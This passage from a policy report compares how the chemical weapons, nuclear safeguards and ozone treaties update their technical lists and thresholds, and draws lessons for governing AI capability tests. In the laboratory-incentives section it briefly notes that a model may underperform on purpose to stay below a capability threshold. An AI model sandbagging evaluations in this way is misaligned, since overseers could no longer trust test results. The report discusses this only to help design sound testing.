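The database has since grown slowly. The July 2025 list contained 25 sets of data on 15 chemicals. Eight of the chemicals were precursors, by-products or breakdown products of the nerve agents that states had added to Schedule 1 in 2019, and two were riot control agents. In May 2025, the OPCW reported that the Validation Group had also evaluated about 350 sets of data on unscheduled chemicals, which had not gone to the Council.

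Politics explains only part of the delay. The OPCW (2026) reports that in 2026 the Group reviewed about 100 sets of data it had earlier postponed and rejected most of them on technical grounds. It also decided not to pursue data on about 50 compounds related to CS, a common tear gas.

Under this compromise the Council decides what the library contains, but each host decides whether inspectors may use the unscheduled part on its territory. The veto mattered little at Salisbury, where Britain wanted the poison identified, but it matters most when the host has something to hide. An AI treaty might contain a similar clause, under which testers could freely run tasks on agreed dangers but would need the host government's consent for anything else. That would protect companies' commercial secrets, but it would also let a government refuse the first test for a danger nobody had foreseen when the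 list was written.

### How a laboratory earns its place

Inspectors who cannot settle a question on site can send samples to at least two outside laboratories. The laboratories must be "designated", a status that a laboratory earns and keeps through proficiency tests. The Secretariat runs one series of tests for environmental samples such as soil and water, and a separate series for biomedical samples.

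Two designated laboratories usually help with an environmental test, one by preparing the samples and the other by marking the results. For the 51st test, an Australian defence laboratory prepared the samples and a Spanish one marked the results, according to the OPCW (2022). Wired-Gov's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention* describes how Britain's defence laboratory helped invent realistic scenarios of suspected chemical releases for the 56th test and spent months checking that the samples met the standard.

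Each participant typically receives three samples, which may be soil, water or a wipe from a surface, along with clean blanks for comparison. Together the samples contain between four and nine added chemicals. Participants are not told which ones, and they could be any chemicals relevant to the treaty, so testing for a short list is not enough. Participants know roughly how sensitive their methods must be, because the rules are written for concentrations of 1 to 10 parts per million or higher.

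A laboratory has 15 calendar days from the samples' arrival to report its findings. Under the OPCW's 1997 performance criteria, it must base each identification on at least two different techniques. It does not have to report how much of a chemical is present.

The marking laboratory evaluates the reports, and participants receive letter grades. To gain and keep its designation, a laboratory needs three As, or two As and a B, in its last three tests (OPCW, 2024). According to Atas (2026), this means a designated laboratory can miss only one added chemical across three consecutive tests. It must normally take a test every calendar year. If it fails, it can lose its designation or have it suspended, and in either case it stops receiving real samples.

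Laboratories from rival countries mark each other's work in this system. In one October test, a Chinese military medical laboratory evaluated the reports of 22 laboratories, including Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, according to Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons*. Nineteen earned an A, two a B and one a C. Livermore has also done the marking, and earned three of its own A grades over 11 years for doing so. Rivals can share the marking much more easily when the correct answers are fixed in advance. The people who prepare the samples record what they put in, so a biased marker would have to contradict that record.

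The test still does not fully match a real investigation. *Sample Proficiency Test exercise* describes an unofficial trial that Livermore ran because the official format at the time told laboratories which container was the blank. In a real case, they would receive three unidentified containers: the sample, a blank and a control.

### Public rules and secret samples

Different bodies control different parts of a proficiency test:

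| What someone has to decide | Who decides it | Do participants know before the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline, number of techniques and criteria for conducting tests | Conference, in 1997 | Yes |
| Grades needed for designation | Executive Council | Yes |
| Working procedures for preparing samples and evaluating results | Secretariat | In outline |
| Chemicals in a particular set of samples | Secretariat and the laboratory that helps it | No |

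States approved the rules in public but left the contents of each test to the Secretariat and those who help it. A government can judge whether a 15-day deadline is fair without knowing what is in the soil samples. If the Council had to approve every set of samples, its 41 member governments would see the answers, and some of them have laboratories taking the test.

This is the most useful precedent here for an AI testing body, which would have the same reason to keep its questions secret. Its members could vote on the threat scenario, the number of attempts, the marking guide and the threshold, and let the staff write the tasks. Secrecy would be imperfect, as it is in the chemical tests, where the laboratory that prepares the samples also belongs to a government. But few people need to know what the samples contain, and a laboratory in a different country can prepare the next set.

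The states, however, insisted on approving the database's contents chemical by chemical, probably because an inspection result can harm them more than a poor grade can. A poor grade embarrasses a laboratory, while a match in an inspection can expose a factory or lead to accusations against a government. An AI test that can delay a company's best model looks more like the inspection, so states that accept secret samples for their chemists may still ask to see the questions before their leading AI company is tested.

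### Where the comparison with AI fails

A sound mass spectrum of sarin from 1997 is still sound in 2026 because the chemical hasn't changed. The OPCW can therefore build its library over decades, and slow approval leaves gaps without making the existing entries less useful. AI test tasks become less useful over time. If they leak into the material on which a company trains its next model, that model may score well because it has seen the answers. Even tasks that stay secret become too easy as models improve. An AI testing body would have to keep replacing its reference material as well as adding to it, so a wait of 292 days would do more damage than it would at the OPCW.

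Laboratories and AI companies also have different incentives. A laboratory wants an A and gains nothing by missing a chemical, so the OPCW can assume that it is trying. A company whose model faces a capability threshold may want a low score, so an AI testing body would have to check whether the model had shown its full ability.

The comparison fits the people who run AI tests better than it fits the models. A preparing laboratory could train a model to have a dangerous skill that appears only under strong elicitation, then send copies to several national institutes without telling them what to look for. Institutes that missed the skill would lose the right to test real models until they did better. Rival governments could agree to such an exam fairly easily, because no company's product would depend on the result.

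## The nuclear inspection annexes and their short amendment procedure

The states that listed the novichok agents took 600 days to do so. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a procedure that looks much quicker. The agency keeps two technical lists of things that states must report, and its governing council can amend either one without any state having to ratify the change. The amendment binds every participating state four months later. The procedure dates from 1997, but by July 2023 nobody had formally proposed an amendment, and there is no sign that anyone has since.

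### What states have to report

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept IAEA safeguards, a system of records and inspections to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In 1991 inspectors learned that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had been running a secret weapons programme with imported equipment. Safeguards then mostly covered material that states had declared, so governments negotiated a Model Additional Protocol to help the IAEA find what states had left out. The IAEA's 35-state Board of Governors approved it on 15 May 1997.

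The model binds a state only if that state chooses to conclude its own protocol on the same terms. About three-quarters of the states with comprehensive safeguards agreements had such a protocol in force by 2023, according to *Panel Discussion*, a summary of a debate among safeguards specialists (Sevini, Rockwood and colleagues, 2023).

Annex I of the protocol lists 15 activities, nearly all of which involve manufacturing nuclear equipment. They include making rotor tubes for the centrifuges that enrich uranium, making machines that chop up used reactor fuel, and building hot cells, which are shielded rooms for handling radioactive material. Once a year, a state must describe the scale of operations at each location where any of these activities takes place. Annex II is a 42-page list of equipment and non-nuclear materials, such as reactor parts and heavy water. A state must report its exports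 of these every quarter and confirm an import if the IAEA asks.

According to Goodman and Stern's *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol*, IAEA analysts compare exporters' reports with importers' reports and check both against public trade data. If the data suggest an unreported export, the IAEA can ask the state for an explanation and may request access to a site. It can also learn something about a country that has no protocol if a supplier declares a sale there.

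The two annexes list what states must report to the IAEA, and do not prohibit anything. A state can make or sell an item whether or not it is listed, but the IAEA may never hear about an unlisted one. The closest AI equivalent would be a list of what developers must report, such as very large training runs. States would presumably agree on such a list more easily than on a test that can delay a model's release, so the failure to update the nuclear annexes is more worrying.

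### The Belgian compromise

Article 16(b) of the model lets the Board amend either annex "upon the advice of an open-ended working group of experts" that the Board sets up. "Open-ended" means any IAEA member may send an expert, whether or not it sits on the Board. The amendment takes effect four months after the Board adopts it.

*Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) traces the clause through the meeting records of Committee 24, where 61 states negotiated the protocol. In an early draft, the IAEA Secretariat proposed a simpler procedure that let the Board change the lists by a two-thirds vote of the members present and voting, with immediate effect.

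Many governments disliked this because most states are on the Board only some of the time. Spain, with support from Mexico, said that parliaments might object to rules made by a body in which their country had no seat. It wanted the General Conference, where every IAEA member has a vote, to approve each change as well, and Brazil and Turkey agreed. Egypt, the Czech Republic and Syria wanted an amendment to apply to a state only with that state's approval. Finland proposed a compromise in which a change would take effect after 90 days except in states that had entered a reservation.

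The Secretariat replied that states were increasingly letting technical agreements change without each party's consent, and that the Board's approval would show broad enough support. Germany seems to have been undecided. It proposed in a working paper that each state's approval be required, but told the committee that this would be cumbersome and would leave different states with different lists.

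Different lists for different countries would have caused practical problems. The IAEA matches exporters' reports with importers' answers, and if one country used the 1997 list and its customer a later one, some mismatches would reflect only the difference between the lists. Finland's opt-out and the demand for individual consent would both have allowed the lists to differ. Approval by the General Conference would have kept the list uniform, but the Conference normally meets once a year, and some delegations thought the extra step would cause needless delay, according to Mayhew in *The Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol*.

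Belgium had said in July 1996 that it could not accept changes by the Board alone. In October it proposed a committee of experts, open to all members, that would review the lists and advise the Board. Spain and Japan liked the idea but still wanted the General Conference to confirm the result. Austria thought the Director General should choose the experts, and Germany thought the Board should. The drafting committee dropped all three additions, so governments choose their own experts. It also dropped the two-thirds rule and let the Board decide under its normal procedures. At Germany's request, it lengthened the delay before a change takes effect from three months to four.

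The compromise probably won support because it met the main complaint while conceding little. States outside the Board could take part while experts were still writing the text, when most of the technical choices get made, but they could not refuse the result afterwards. Germany preferred it to the amendment procedure in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which it considered very complicated. States have never used the procedure for the nuclear annexes, though they have since used the Convention's once.

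The experts' advice does not bind the Board, which can reject or rewrite it. But when the Board approved the protocol, it said the working groups would make decisions according to the Board's established practice. Goodman and Stern take this to mean consensus, unless the participants decide otherwise. So any IAEA member that joins a working group can probably hold up the group's report, even if that member has no protocol and would not have to report anything. Under the Secretariat's draft, a dozen Board members would have had to vote together to stop a change.

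### Leaving tritium for later

The promise of easy amendment also helped the committee finish. Its longest argument over Annex I concerned three materials with both nuclear and ordinary uses: beryllium, boron-10 and tritium. Australia and others wanted states to report facilities that recover tritium, which can boost the yield of a simple fission bomb. Japan had argued that tritium matters only for hydrogen bombs, and that safeguards against atomic bombs would be enough because nobody can build a hydrogen bomb without first having an atomic one. The Secretariat made a strong case for all three materials but then conceded.

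The chairman settled the matter by putting forward only the items on which the committee agreed. He encouraged states to report the other three voluntarily, and reminded delegates that they had adopted a simplified procedure because they expected to review the annexes more often than the rest of the protocol. Delegates who had lost the argument could hope for another chance, but as of 2023 they had not had one.

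Negotiators of an AI treaty will be tempted to do the same. If they cannot agree whether to test for the ability to manipulate people, for example, they can leave that test off the first list and point to the amendment clause. Because the clause makes the concession look temporary, whoever gives way should ask who will be responsible for raising the subject again.

### How far the lists have drifted apart

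The negotiators took Annex II from the "trigger list" kept by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries that agree on common conditions for nuclear sales. The list covers specialised equipment whose export triggers a requirement for IAEA safeguards in the receiving country.

The IAEA had already borrowed this list in 1993 for a voluntary reporting scheme. The Secretariat wanted states to use the suppliers' list "as amended from time to time", so that updates would carry over automatically. The Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, insisted that changes should count only once the Board had approved them. They had good reason, since they would otherwise have been following rules written by a suppliers' group they did not belong to. But as a result, somebody has to update the IAEA's copy by hand when the suppliers' list changes.

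Committee 24 accepted the copy with little debate. Mayhew quotes an IAEA official who could not imagine a list that more experts had discussed at greater length, and a German delegate who was sure the Board would not want anyone to spend years going over it again.

The suppliers have kept revising the original. Goodman and Stern give the number of revisions as 14 in one place and 13 in another, and both are right because the counts start from different documents. The IAEA publishes the suppliers' rules in a numbered series, listed on its page *Communications Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1978). The first version appeared in 1978, Revision 1 in July 1992 and Revision 2 in October 1995. Revision 14, from 2019, was the latest when Goodman and Stern were writing in July 2023. Slides by the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) date Revision 15 to 21 April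 2026.

| Counting from | Revisions by July 2023 | Revisions by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The first version, 1978 | 14 | 15 |
| Revision 1, the basis of the voluntary scheme | 13 | 14 |
| Revision 2, the probable basis of Annex II | 12 | 13 |

The last row best shows how far Annex II has fallen behind. Goodman and Stern trace the annex to a modification of April 1994, but Rosenthal and colleagues and the 2023 panel both trace it to Revision 2, which came later. Revision 2 is more likely, because Annex II copied the voluntary list, which the Board updated in March 1996 to include a change from Revision 2.

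Even 13 overstates the difference, since a revision can change the conditions of sale rather than the equipment. The main change in Revision 10, for example, was a stricter rule on who may buy enrichment and reprocessing technology (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2011, *New Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines for the export of sensitive technologies*). Sevini and colleagues count ten items that suppliers added to the list between 1997 and 2019: four in 1997, one each in 2000 and 2007, and four in 2013. The first four appeared in Revision 3, which the IAEA published on 16 September 1997, so Annex II was out of date four months after the Board approved it.

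One of the more important missing items is equipment for making uranium tetrachloride, the feed for electromagnetic enrichment. Iraq had relied heavily on that method, but the annex that governments wrote in response to Iraq covers only the separators, not the equipment that prepares their feed. The suppliers added that equipment to their own list in 2000. Mayhew's think tank, the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, examined 38 technologies that the annexes do not cover and published case studies of 12. The 38 include electrorefiners, which some newer methods of reprocessing used fuel require. Mayhew also thinks a review might remove items such as nuclear-grade graphite, which has become so widely available that reports on it may no longer help.

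### Why nobody has proposed a change

In 1997 the Board agreed to set up a working group "whenever amendments were proposed", according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1997). Either the Secretariat or a member state may propose one, so formally a single letter should be enough to start the process. But no rule requires anyone to write that letter, and Article 16 sets no date for a review. Sevini and colleagues add that the Secretariat and the member states would each prefer the other to move first.

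The voluntary scheme shows how much updates depend on the Secretariat proposing them. The Secretariat proposed updates to the voluntary list in October 1994 and February 1996, and the Board approved them in December 1994 and March 1996. The same Board, dealing with almost the same list, took a month or two each time. After May 1997 the Secretariat stopped proposing updates even to the voluntary list. Goodman and Stern suggest that binding reports under the protocol had made voluntary ones seem unnecessary. The IAEA was also trying to persuade governments to sign protocols, and may not have wanted to lengthen the list while they were still deciding.

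In 2005 the Board set up Committee 25 to look for further ways to strengthen safeguards. The Secretariat told the committee in 2006 that a review of the annexes would be useful, and suggested that it recommend a working group to the Board. The committee could not agree on any recommendations. Mayhew blames its politics, which he thinks drove the process from the start, and the 2023 panel treats the committee as an example of how not to run a technical review.

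The suppliers' group also decides by consensus, among 48 governments that include Russia, China and the United States, yet it agreed 54 amendments to its two control lists in a single review between 2010 and 2013. These figures come from the group's own account, which the IAEA published as *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). They suggest that consensus does not by itself prevent amendments. The group has no formal secretariat or general budget, but its governments can agree changes at a yearly meeting, and since 2013 it has been able to ask a technical group whether entries are obsolete.

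The comparison has limits. The suppliers choose their members and their guidelines are not legally binding, so a government that dislikes a new entry gives up less by allowing it. The suppliers' history is better evidence that routine matters. Between 1978 and 1991 the group was inactive, although its guidelines were in force. It resumed work after a treaty review conference in 1990 had called for tighter controls and the discoveries in Iraq had shown why they were needed. It has made regular changes since.

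Governments may also see little reason to amend the annexes. An amendment would give companies and officials more to report, and some states fear that they would have to change the laws that implement their protocols. The benefit goes to IAEA analysts, whose work is mostly confidential. Goodman and Stern, Mayhew and the panel all base their arguments on gaps in the lists, but none cites a case in which the IAEA missed something important because an annex was out of date. The gaps might be fairly harmless, since analysts have other sources, but governments cannot easily judge this from outside. In the suppliers' group, by contrast, the governments that revise the list also use it to license exports, and each benefits when its competitors follow the same rules.

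Disuse has itself become an obstacle over time. Goodman and Stern write that what was meant to be a simple process has come to look like a significant hurdle. Mayhew worries that the clause could go unused for so long that any use of it would be a political act. The backlog makes this worse, because every extra item gives another government something to oppose. In 1998 a proposal could have covered the four items that suppliers had just added. One made today would have to deal with ten or more, along with new reactor designs and perhaps the materials that the committee left out in 1997.

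This cannot explain the early years, when the procedure had not yet had time to fall into neglect. Most of the delay probably arose because nobody had a duty to start the process and few governments could see the benefits. The one serious attempt then failed because it needed consensus. If this is right, the annexes would look the same even if Article 16 had let amendments take effect in four days instead of four months.

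### How to restart the process

Most of the proposed remedies are meant to clarify the benefits of amending the annexes before anyone invokes Article 16. Goodman and Stern want the Secretariat to consider explaining the effects of particular changes. They also suggest asking the national programmes that give the IAEA technical support whether a list from the 1990s leaves significant gaps, and whether the current list would fill them. Sevini and colleagues propose that the agency's advisory group on safeguards study what amendments would mean for member states.

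The panel also recommends moving slowly toward the formal step. The Secretariat would first talk informally with a few countries that have the technology, then consult more countries, and then brief all members to gauge support. The Board would set up the working group only near the end. This approach lowers the risk of another Committee 25, but the first countries consulted would be much the same as those in the suppliers' group. States that objected in 1993 to adopting that group's decisions may therefore feel that it has already decided the matter.

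Goodman and Stern see the voluntary scheme as another way to introduce the newer items. The Board can update the scheme's list without a working group, and governments that want the newer items could start reporting them while the others watch. Voluntary reporting got around a similar deadlock in the early 1990s and led to the binding annex. However, although 35 states and the European Union had committed to take part in the scheme by 2022, few had sent reports.

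Mayhew proposes that the Board review the annexes regularly, whether or not anyone wants a change, and perhaps eventually make the working group permanent. Regular reviews would most directly address the problem that no government makes the first move, because putting the subject on the agenda would no longer signal a government's intentions. They would also keep each package of changes small. But delegates can end up meeting, noting developments and changing nothing.

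An AI treaty could add more pressure by requiring the staff who run each test to propose a replacement every year, while the old test stays in force. This would be safer than making each test expire after a year unless members renew or replace it, because under consensus a government that wanted no test could block agreement until the old one lapsed. The staff would be the first to notice that every new model passes, and unlike a government, they could propose a stricter test without seeming to aim it at a rival.

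## Nuclear thresholds set without a treaty vote

Under Article 16(b), the IAEA's Board can change the reporting annexes without any state ratifying the change, but it has never done so. Some of the agency's most important numbers should be even easier to change, because they are not in the safeguards agreements. The staff adopted them in the 1970s on the advice of a small group of experts, and could in principle adopt new ones the same way. The best known of these numbers were still the same more than 40 years later.

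### Numbers outside the agreements

Most states without nuclear weapons have a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, based on a model that governments negotiated in 1970 and 1971. The agreements aim for "timely detection" of any diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material. Diversion means removing material from peaceful use for weapons or for an unknown purpose. The model gives no number for either quoted phrase. Without numbers, inspectors cannot work out how many containers to measure or how often to visit a plant.

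The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for manufacturing losses. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. Inspectors aim to notice if that much goes missing, and timeliness goals set how quickly they should do so. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) lists the goals as one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium outside used fuel, three months for the same materials in used fuel, and one year for materials such as low-enriched uranium.

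In a booklet from the early 1980s, the IAEA explained that choosing such figures required policy as well as physics. It called the figures provisional and treated them as guidelines. At a few plants handling low-enriched uranium, measurement errors were so large that inspectors aimed to detect a loss of up to five significant quantities instead of one.

The agency also had to decide how sure its inspectors should be. When they measured samples, they aimed for a 90–95% chance of detecting a loss and less than a 5% chance of a false alarm. An AI testing body would face a similar choice, since a model that scores 64% against a threshold of 65% may have fallen below it by chance. Negotiators could set the threshold themselves and still leave the margin of error to the staff.

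The IAEA's older safeguards rules, from the 1960s, include some numerical limits in their text, such as the 1 kg of plutonium and enriched uranium that a state can ask to exempt from safeguards. Under the 1968 version, reprinted in *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), an agreement that uses an earlier version keeps its old terms unless every state party to it asks for the new ones. Such a limit could therefore differ between countries, whereas a new significant quantity could apply everywhere at once without any state's consent.

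### Who chose them

The figures came from the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI), which the Director General set up in 1975. Japan had pushed for the group as one of its conditions for ratifying the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Briefing by Carl Bennett on Forthcoming Meeting of Standing Advisory Group* (1980), the transcript of a December 1977 talk by the group's American member. Bennett thought Japan wanted one more assurance that the IAEA would treat it like every other country. Japan originally wanted SAGSI to answer to the Board, which would have given the governments on it the experts' advice about the numbers directly, but it gave way when the Director General objected.

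The Director General chooses the group's members from government nominees. The group had ten members at first and 17 when Carlson, an Australian official who chaired it from 2001 to 2006, described it in *SAGSI*. Members serve as individuals, but they need their governments' consent and usually work in their countries' safeguards establishments. The US government paid Bennett's salary, and he kept informed of its positions but did not consider himself bound by them. Therefore, only governments with a national in the group have an informal say in the thresholds.

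The IAEA's staff wanted SAGSI to begin with the numbers, but its members insisted on first designing an annual report on the agency's inspections. Many of them thought nothing would improve until the agency had to account for its work. SAGSI recommended figures in 1977, and the agency accepted them as guidelines. The quantities matched estimates that the IAEA attributes to a 1967 UN report. The staff then presented the goals to the Board in the report for 1977, part of the annual series that SAGSI's members had insisted on.

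The secretariat raised the question, its advisory group, SAGSI, drafted the answer, the secretariat approved it, and the Board heard about it afterwards. The secretariat does not share SAGSI's reports with member states, and in 1989 it stopped giving the Board regular outlines of the group's work. Carlson found the secrecy regrettable but thought it might be for the best, given how political the Board had become.

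### An eightfold disagreement

Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued in the 1990s that the IAEA's significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium were technically indefensible and should be cut by a factor of about eight. If they were right, inspectors could meet all their goals and still miss enough material for a weapon.

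The IAEA had given its reasons in the booklet, before this criticism appeared. It accepted that countries with nuclear weapons could make a weapon with less material, but treated this as a special case that it did not need to plan for. It also wanted targets that inspectors could meet. At plants that handle material in bulk, measurement errors were generally about 1% of the total, which at a large plant could already exceed a significant quantity. If that quantity had been cut to an eighth, the errors could have exceeded it at many more plants.

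The argument about special cases has probably weakened as technical knowledge has spread. The argument about measurement is a good reason to set modest targets at particular plants, but a poor reason to keep the definition. The IAEA could define a smaller significant quantity and admit that it cannot always detect the loss of that amount. It already made a similar admission at the plants where it aimed to detect the loss of five significant quantities.

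Cutting the number would also have been expensive and embarrassing. The agency would have had to explain why its earlier assurances relied on a larger figure, and it would have needed many more inspections. In 1981 it was carrying out only about 54% of the routine inspection effort it had agreed with states. More inspectors cost more money, and the Board needs a two-thirds majority to set the budget. So although states did not have to approve the number, a stricter one would have had little effect unless they approved the money for more inspections.

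*A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today* (Mayhew, 2021) still gives the figures as 8 kg and 25 kg. The timeliness goals, however, became looser. In the early 1980s the goal for plutonium and highly enriched uranium was two to three weeks, and by 2005 it was a month. Cochran objected that a well-prepared state could make weapon parts in less time than that, and that even prompt detection would leave diplomats too little time to respond. Inspections were less frequent than even the looser goals required, because the agency lacked resources and member countries resisted. When staff can change a number without a vote, they can relax it as easily as tighten it, and here most of the pressure was probably to relax it.

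### One vote each, and usually no vote

The Board has 35 members, 13 designated and 22 elected. Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the leading country in any of eight regions that has none of the ten. The General Conference elects the other members for two-year terms, nearly all by regional quota. Most elected members cannot serve two terms in a row, but the Board can designate the same advanced countries every year. A country with an advanced nuclear industry can therefore keep its seat indefinitely, although every member has one vote.

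Under the IAEA's Statute, also reprinted in *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, a simple majority of members present and voting decides most questions. Budget decisions need a two-thirds majority.

| If all 35 members vote | Votes to adopt | Votes that can block |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision | 18 | 18 |
| Budget | 24 | 12 |

No Board member has a veto. A quorum is 24 members, so as few as 13 votes can sometimes be enough to pass a decision. The Director General works under the Board's authority and control, so a majority could order the staff to adopt a smaller significant quantity or drop a new inspection method.

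The Board often decides without voting. The chair sums up the discussion, and if members accept the summary, it becomes the Board's decision. The Board has handled even findings of non-compliance this way, including Romania's in 1992, according to Rockwood, an IAEA lawyer from 1985 to 2013, in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*. Seeking consensus gives one unhappy government more influence than its single vote, but only over matters that need a Board decision. If the staff can act without a Board decision, that government may need the support of 17 others to stop them.

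### Russia asks who decides

From the 1980s, inspectors followed the Safeguards Criteria, the IAEA's lists of what to check at each type of plant and how often, so they did much the same at similar plants in every country. After missing Iraq's secret programme, the agency began to look at each state as a whole. Under what it later called the state-level concept, staff study how each country could technically acquire material for a weapon, decide which steps they most need to detect, and plan its inspections accordingly. If they are confident that a country has no hidden plant for extracting plutonium, for example, they might inspect a power reactor there once a year instead of four times.

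The staff wanted to spend a tight budget where it mattered most. The figures below come from the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) and exclude states with other kinds of agreement.

| Group in 2014 | States | Share of safeguarded material | Share of safeguards budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored plans already in use | 53 | 75% | About 50% |
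| Additional Protocol in force, but the IAEA had not yet concluded that all material was in peaceful use | 54 | About 2% | About 8% |
| Comprehensive agreement only | 55 | 2% | More than 20% |

The change came gradually. The Board took note of an early version of the approach in 2002, and the term "state-level concept" appeared in the annual report for 2004. In 2010 the head of the safeguards department called for a stronger focus on the state level. Mayhew writes that this gave member states the impression that the practice was new. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2014), some states could not tell whether the agency's successive names for its approach meant the same thing.

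Russia attacked the concept at the Board's meeting in June 2012. This surprised many people, because Russia had supported earlier reforms and, as a nuclear-weapon state, has no comprehensive agreement itself. Argentina and Brazil were also in dispute with the agency, according to Foreign Policy Blogs (2012). Russia later accused the secretariat of making decisions "behind closed doors".

According to *Russia's Safeguards Problem* (Hibbs, 2012), Russia wanted to know which facts about a state would count, and worried about the use of other governments' intelligence. It also complained of double standards, since the IAEA had condemned Iran but had not found South Korea in non-compliance over undeclared enrichment. Most people Hibbs asked thought the real problem was Russia's relationship with the West. But the questions were reasonable whatever the motive. In 2011, the Board found Syria in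 non-compliance, largely on the basis of American intelligence.

Russia also said that the Board should approve the concept. The secretariat replied that it alone made policy on how to carry out safeguards, and relied partly on the fact that the Board had taken note of the 2002 framework. But Rockwood, who defends the secretariat, says that taking note signals neither approval nor disapproval, although the title of an IAEA web page she cites calls the 2002 decision an approval. Russia had a point here, because if taking note counts as permission, a government has to object to every document whose consequences it has not fully understood.

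The secretariat had a good case too. The Board had delegated implementing safeguards agreements to the Director General, and since 2006 the General Conference had urged the secretariat to use state-level approaches. The Board usually seeks consensus, so requiring its approval would also have given Russia a good chance of blocking the change.

### Two reports and a closed list

In September 2012 the General Conference asked the Director General, Yukiya Amano, to explain the concept to the Board. In his first report, the IAEA's 11-page *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013), Amano asked the Board only to take note. Many members supported it, but others were hostile. According to people who were present, one senior official said that the new concept differed from the 2002 framework and another said that they were the same. The Board took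 note of the report and of Amano's promise to write a second one. The General Conference then described the second report as one for the Board's "consideration and action".

The staff spent much of the next year finding out what governments wanted to know. They invited written comments and held six technical meetings between January and July 2014. In the second report, which was several times longer, Amano made several commitments:

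- Staff would consider only six kinds of fact about a state, such as its nuclear facilities and the type of agreement it has.
- The concept would create no new rights or duties, and would not change the interpretation of existing ones.
- The IAEA would not use it to obtain Additional Protocol access from states without a protocol.
- Staff would consult each state while developing its plan, and would keep the Board informed.

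In the second report, Amano restated the Director General's delegated authority and again asked the Board only to take note, without conceding a right of approval. The plans remained internal documents, though staff would discuss the relevant parts with each state. The IAEA would still use information from other governments after checking it. One of the six factors was how well a state cooperates with the agency, which leaves some room for judgement.

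The second report was well received, even by some of the louder critics, and Mayhew credits the consultations. The critics had won a closed list and a fuller explanation, and the staff kept control of the method. By 2016 the staff had updated all 53 existing plans, according to NTI. Russia continued to challenge the secretariat's choices. In 2020 it objected to the priority the staff gave to possible undeclared material in Iran, as Hibbs describes in *Iran on the boil in the IAEA boardroom*.

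### How far the staff can go

The secretariat relied on similar authority for the significant quantities and the state-level concept, so authority alone does not explain why states revolted only against the concept. The quantities are public and the same for every country, while the tailored plans are confidential, differ between countries, and may be influenced by a rival's intelligence. States seem willing to let staff set even an important number if it applies to everyone, but want more control when staff decide how closely to examine a particular government. Two examples from one agency are limited evidence, though, and the quarrels over Syria and Iran made it harder for the secretariat to win states' trust in 2012.

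A significant quantity also has milder consequences than an AI threshold would. Inspectors use it to decide how hard to look, while a 65% threshold could hold up a company's best model. States would probably insist on approving that threshold from the start. They might leave the number of attempts to the staff, until a government noticed that three attempts instead of two would put its company's model over the limit. The staff would be safest fixing one rule for all companies before anyone knew which models it would catch. If tests had to differ between companies, a closed list of permitted reasons would help, as it did in Vienna.

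None of this would keep the numbers up to date. SAGSI's terms of reference already include advising on whether the IAEA's technical parameters remain valid as circumstances change. Because its reports are confidential, most governments cannot tell whether it has reconsidered the 8 kg figure and kept it, or has not reviewed it for years. An AI testing body could require its staff to publish their reasons for keeping or changing each number every year.

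## Votes weighted by stake in the ozone and ship safety treaties

The IAEA's staff could change a significant quantity without a vote, but they did not do so for more than 40 years. The governments in the ozone treaty have to agree on every change to its limits, yet they have changed them at seven meetings since 1990. Each government has one vote, but the treaty at first also required the winning side to account for at least half of all members' consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals. The main treaty on ship safety still takes account of the size of members' fleets. Both treaties are useful precedents for governments that want votes on AI tests to reflect how much AI each country has.

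### Changing a limit without ratification

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans. A country's limit is usually a percentage of what it consumed in a base year. Some chemicals do more damage per tonne than others, so countries multiply each chemical's tonnage by its "ozone-depleting potential" before adding up the results.

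Article 2(9) lets the parties change both the limits and the multipliers through a decision called an adjustment. The first three steps below follow the copy of the treaty published by Japan's economy ministry, METI, and the last comes from the University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*.

1. Expert panels assess the science, the technology and the costs at least every four years. Any adjustment has to build on their assessments.
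2. The treaty's secretariat sends a proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
3. The parties try to reach consensus. If every effort fails, they can vote "as a last resort", and a two-thirds majority of those present and voting is the basic requirement.
4. The depositary, who keeps the treaty's official records, notifies the parties. Six months later the adjustment binds all of them, including any that voted against it.

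On 7 December 1995, for example, the parties lowered the cap on industrial countries' use of HCFCs, a less harmful substitute for CFCs. The cap had been a country's 1989 HCFC use plus 3.1% of its CFC consumption that year, and the parties cut the 3.1% to 2.8%. The change took effect 242 days later, on 5 August 1996, without any parliament having to ratify it.

The short route covers only chemicals that the treaty already lists. Adding a new one takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The parties used both routes at their 1997 meeting. The adjustments needed six months to take effect, while the amendment needed 20 ratifications, according to a notice reproduced by the University of Oregon. The Kigali Amendment, which added a group of greenhouse gases called HFCs, took seven years to negotiate. Ten years after its adoption, 175 of the 198 parties had ratified it,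 according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

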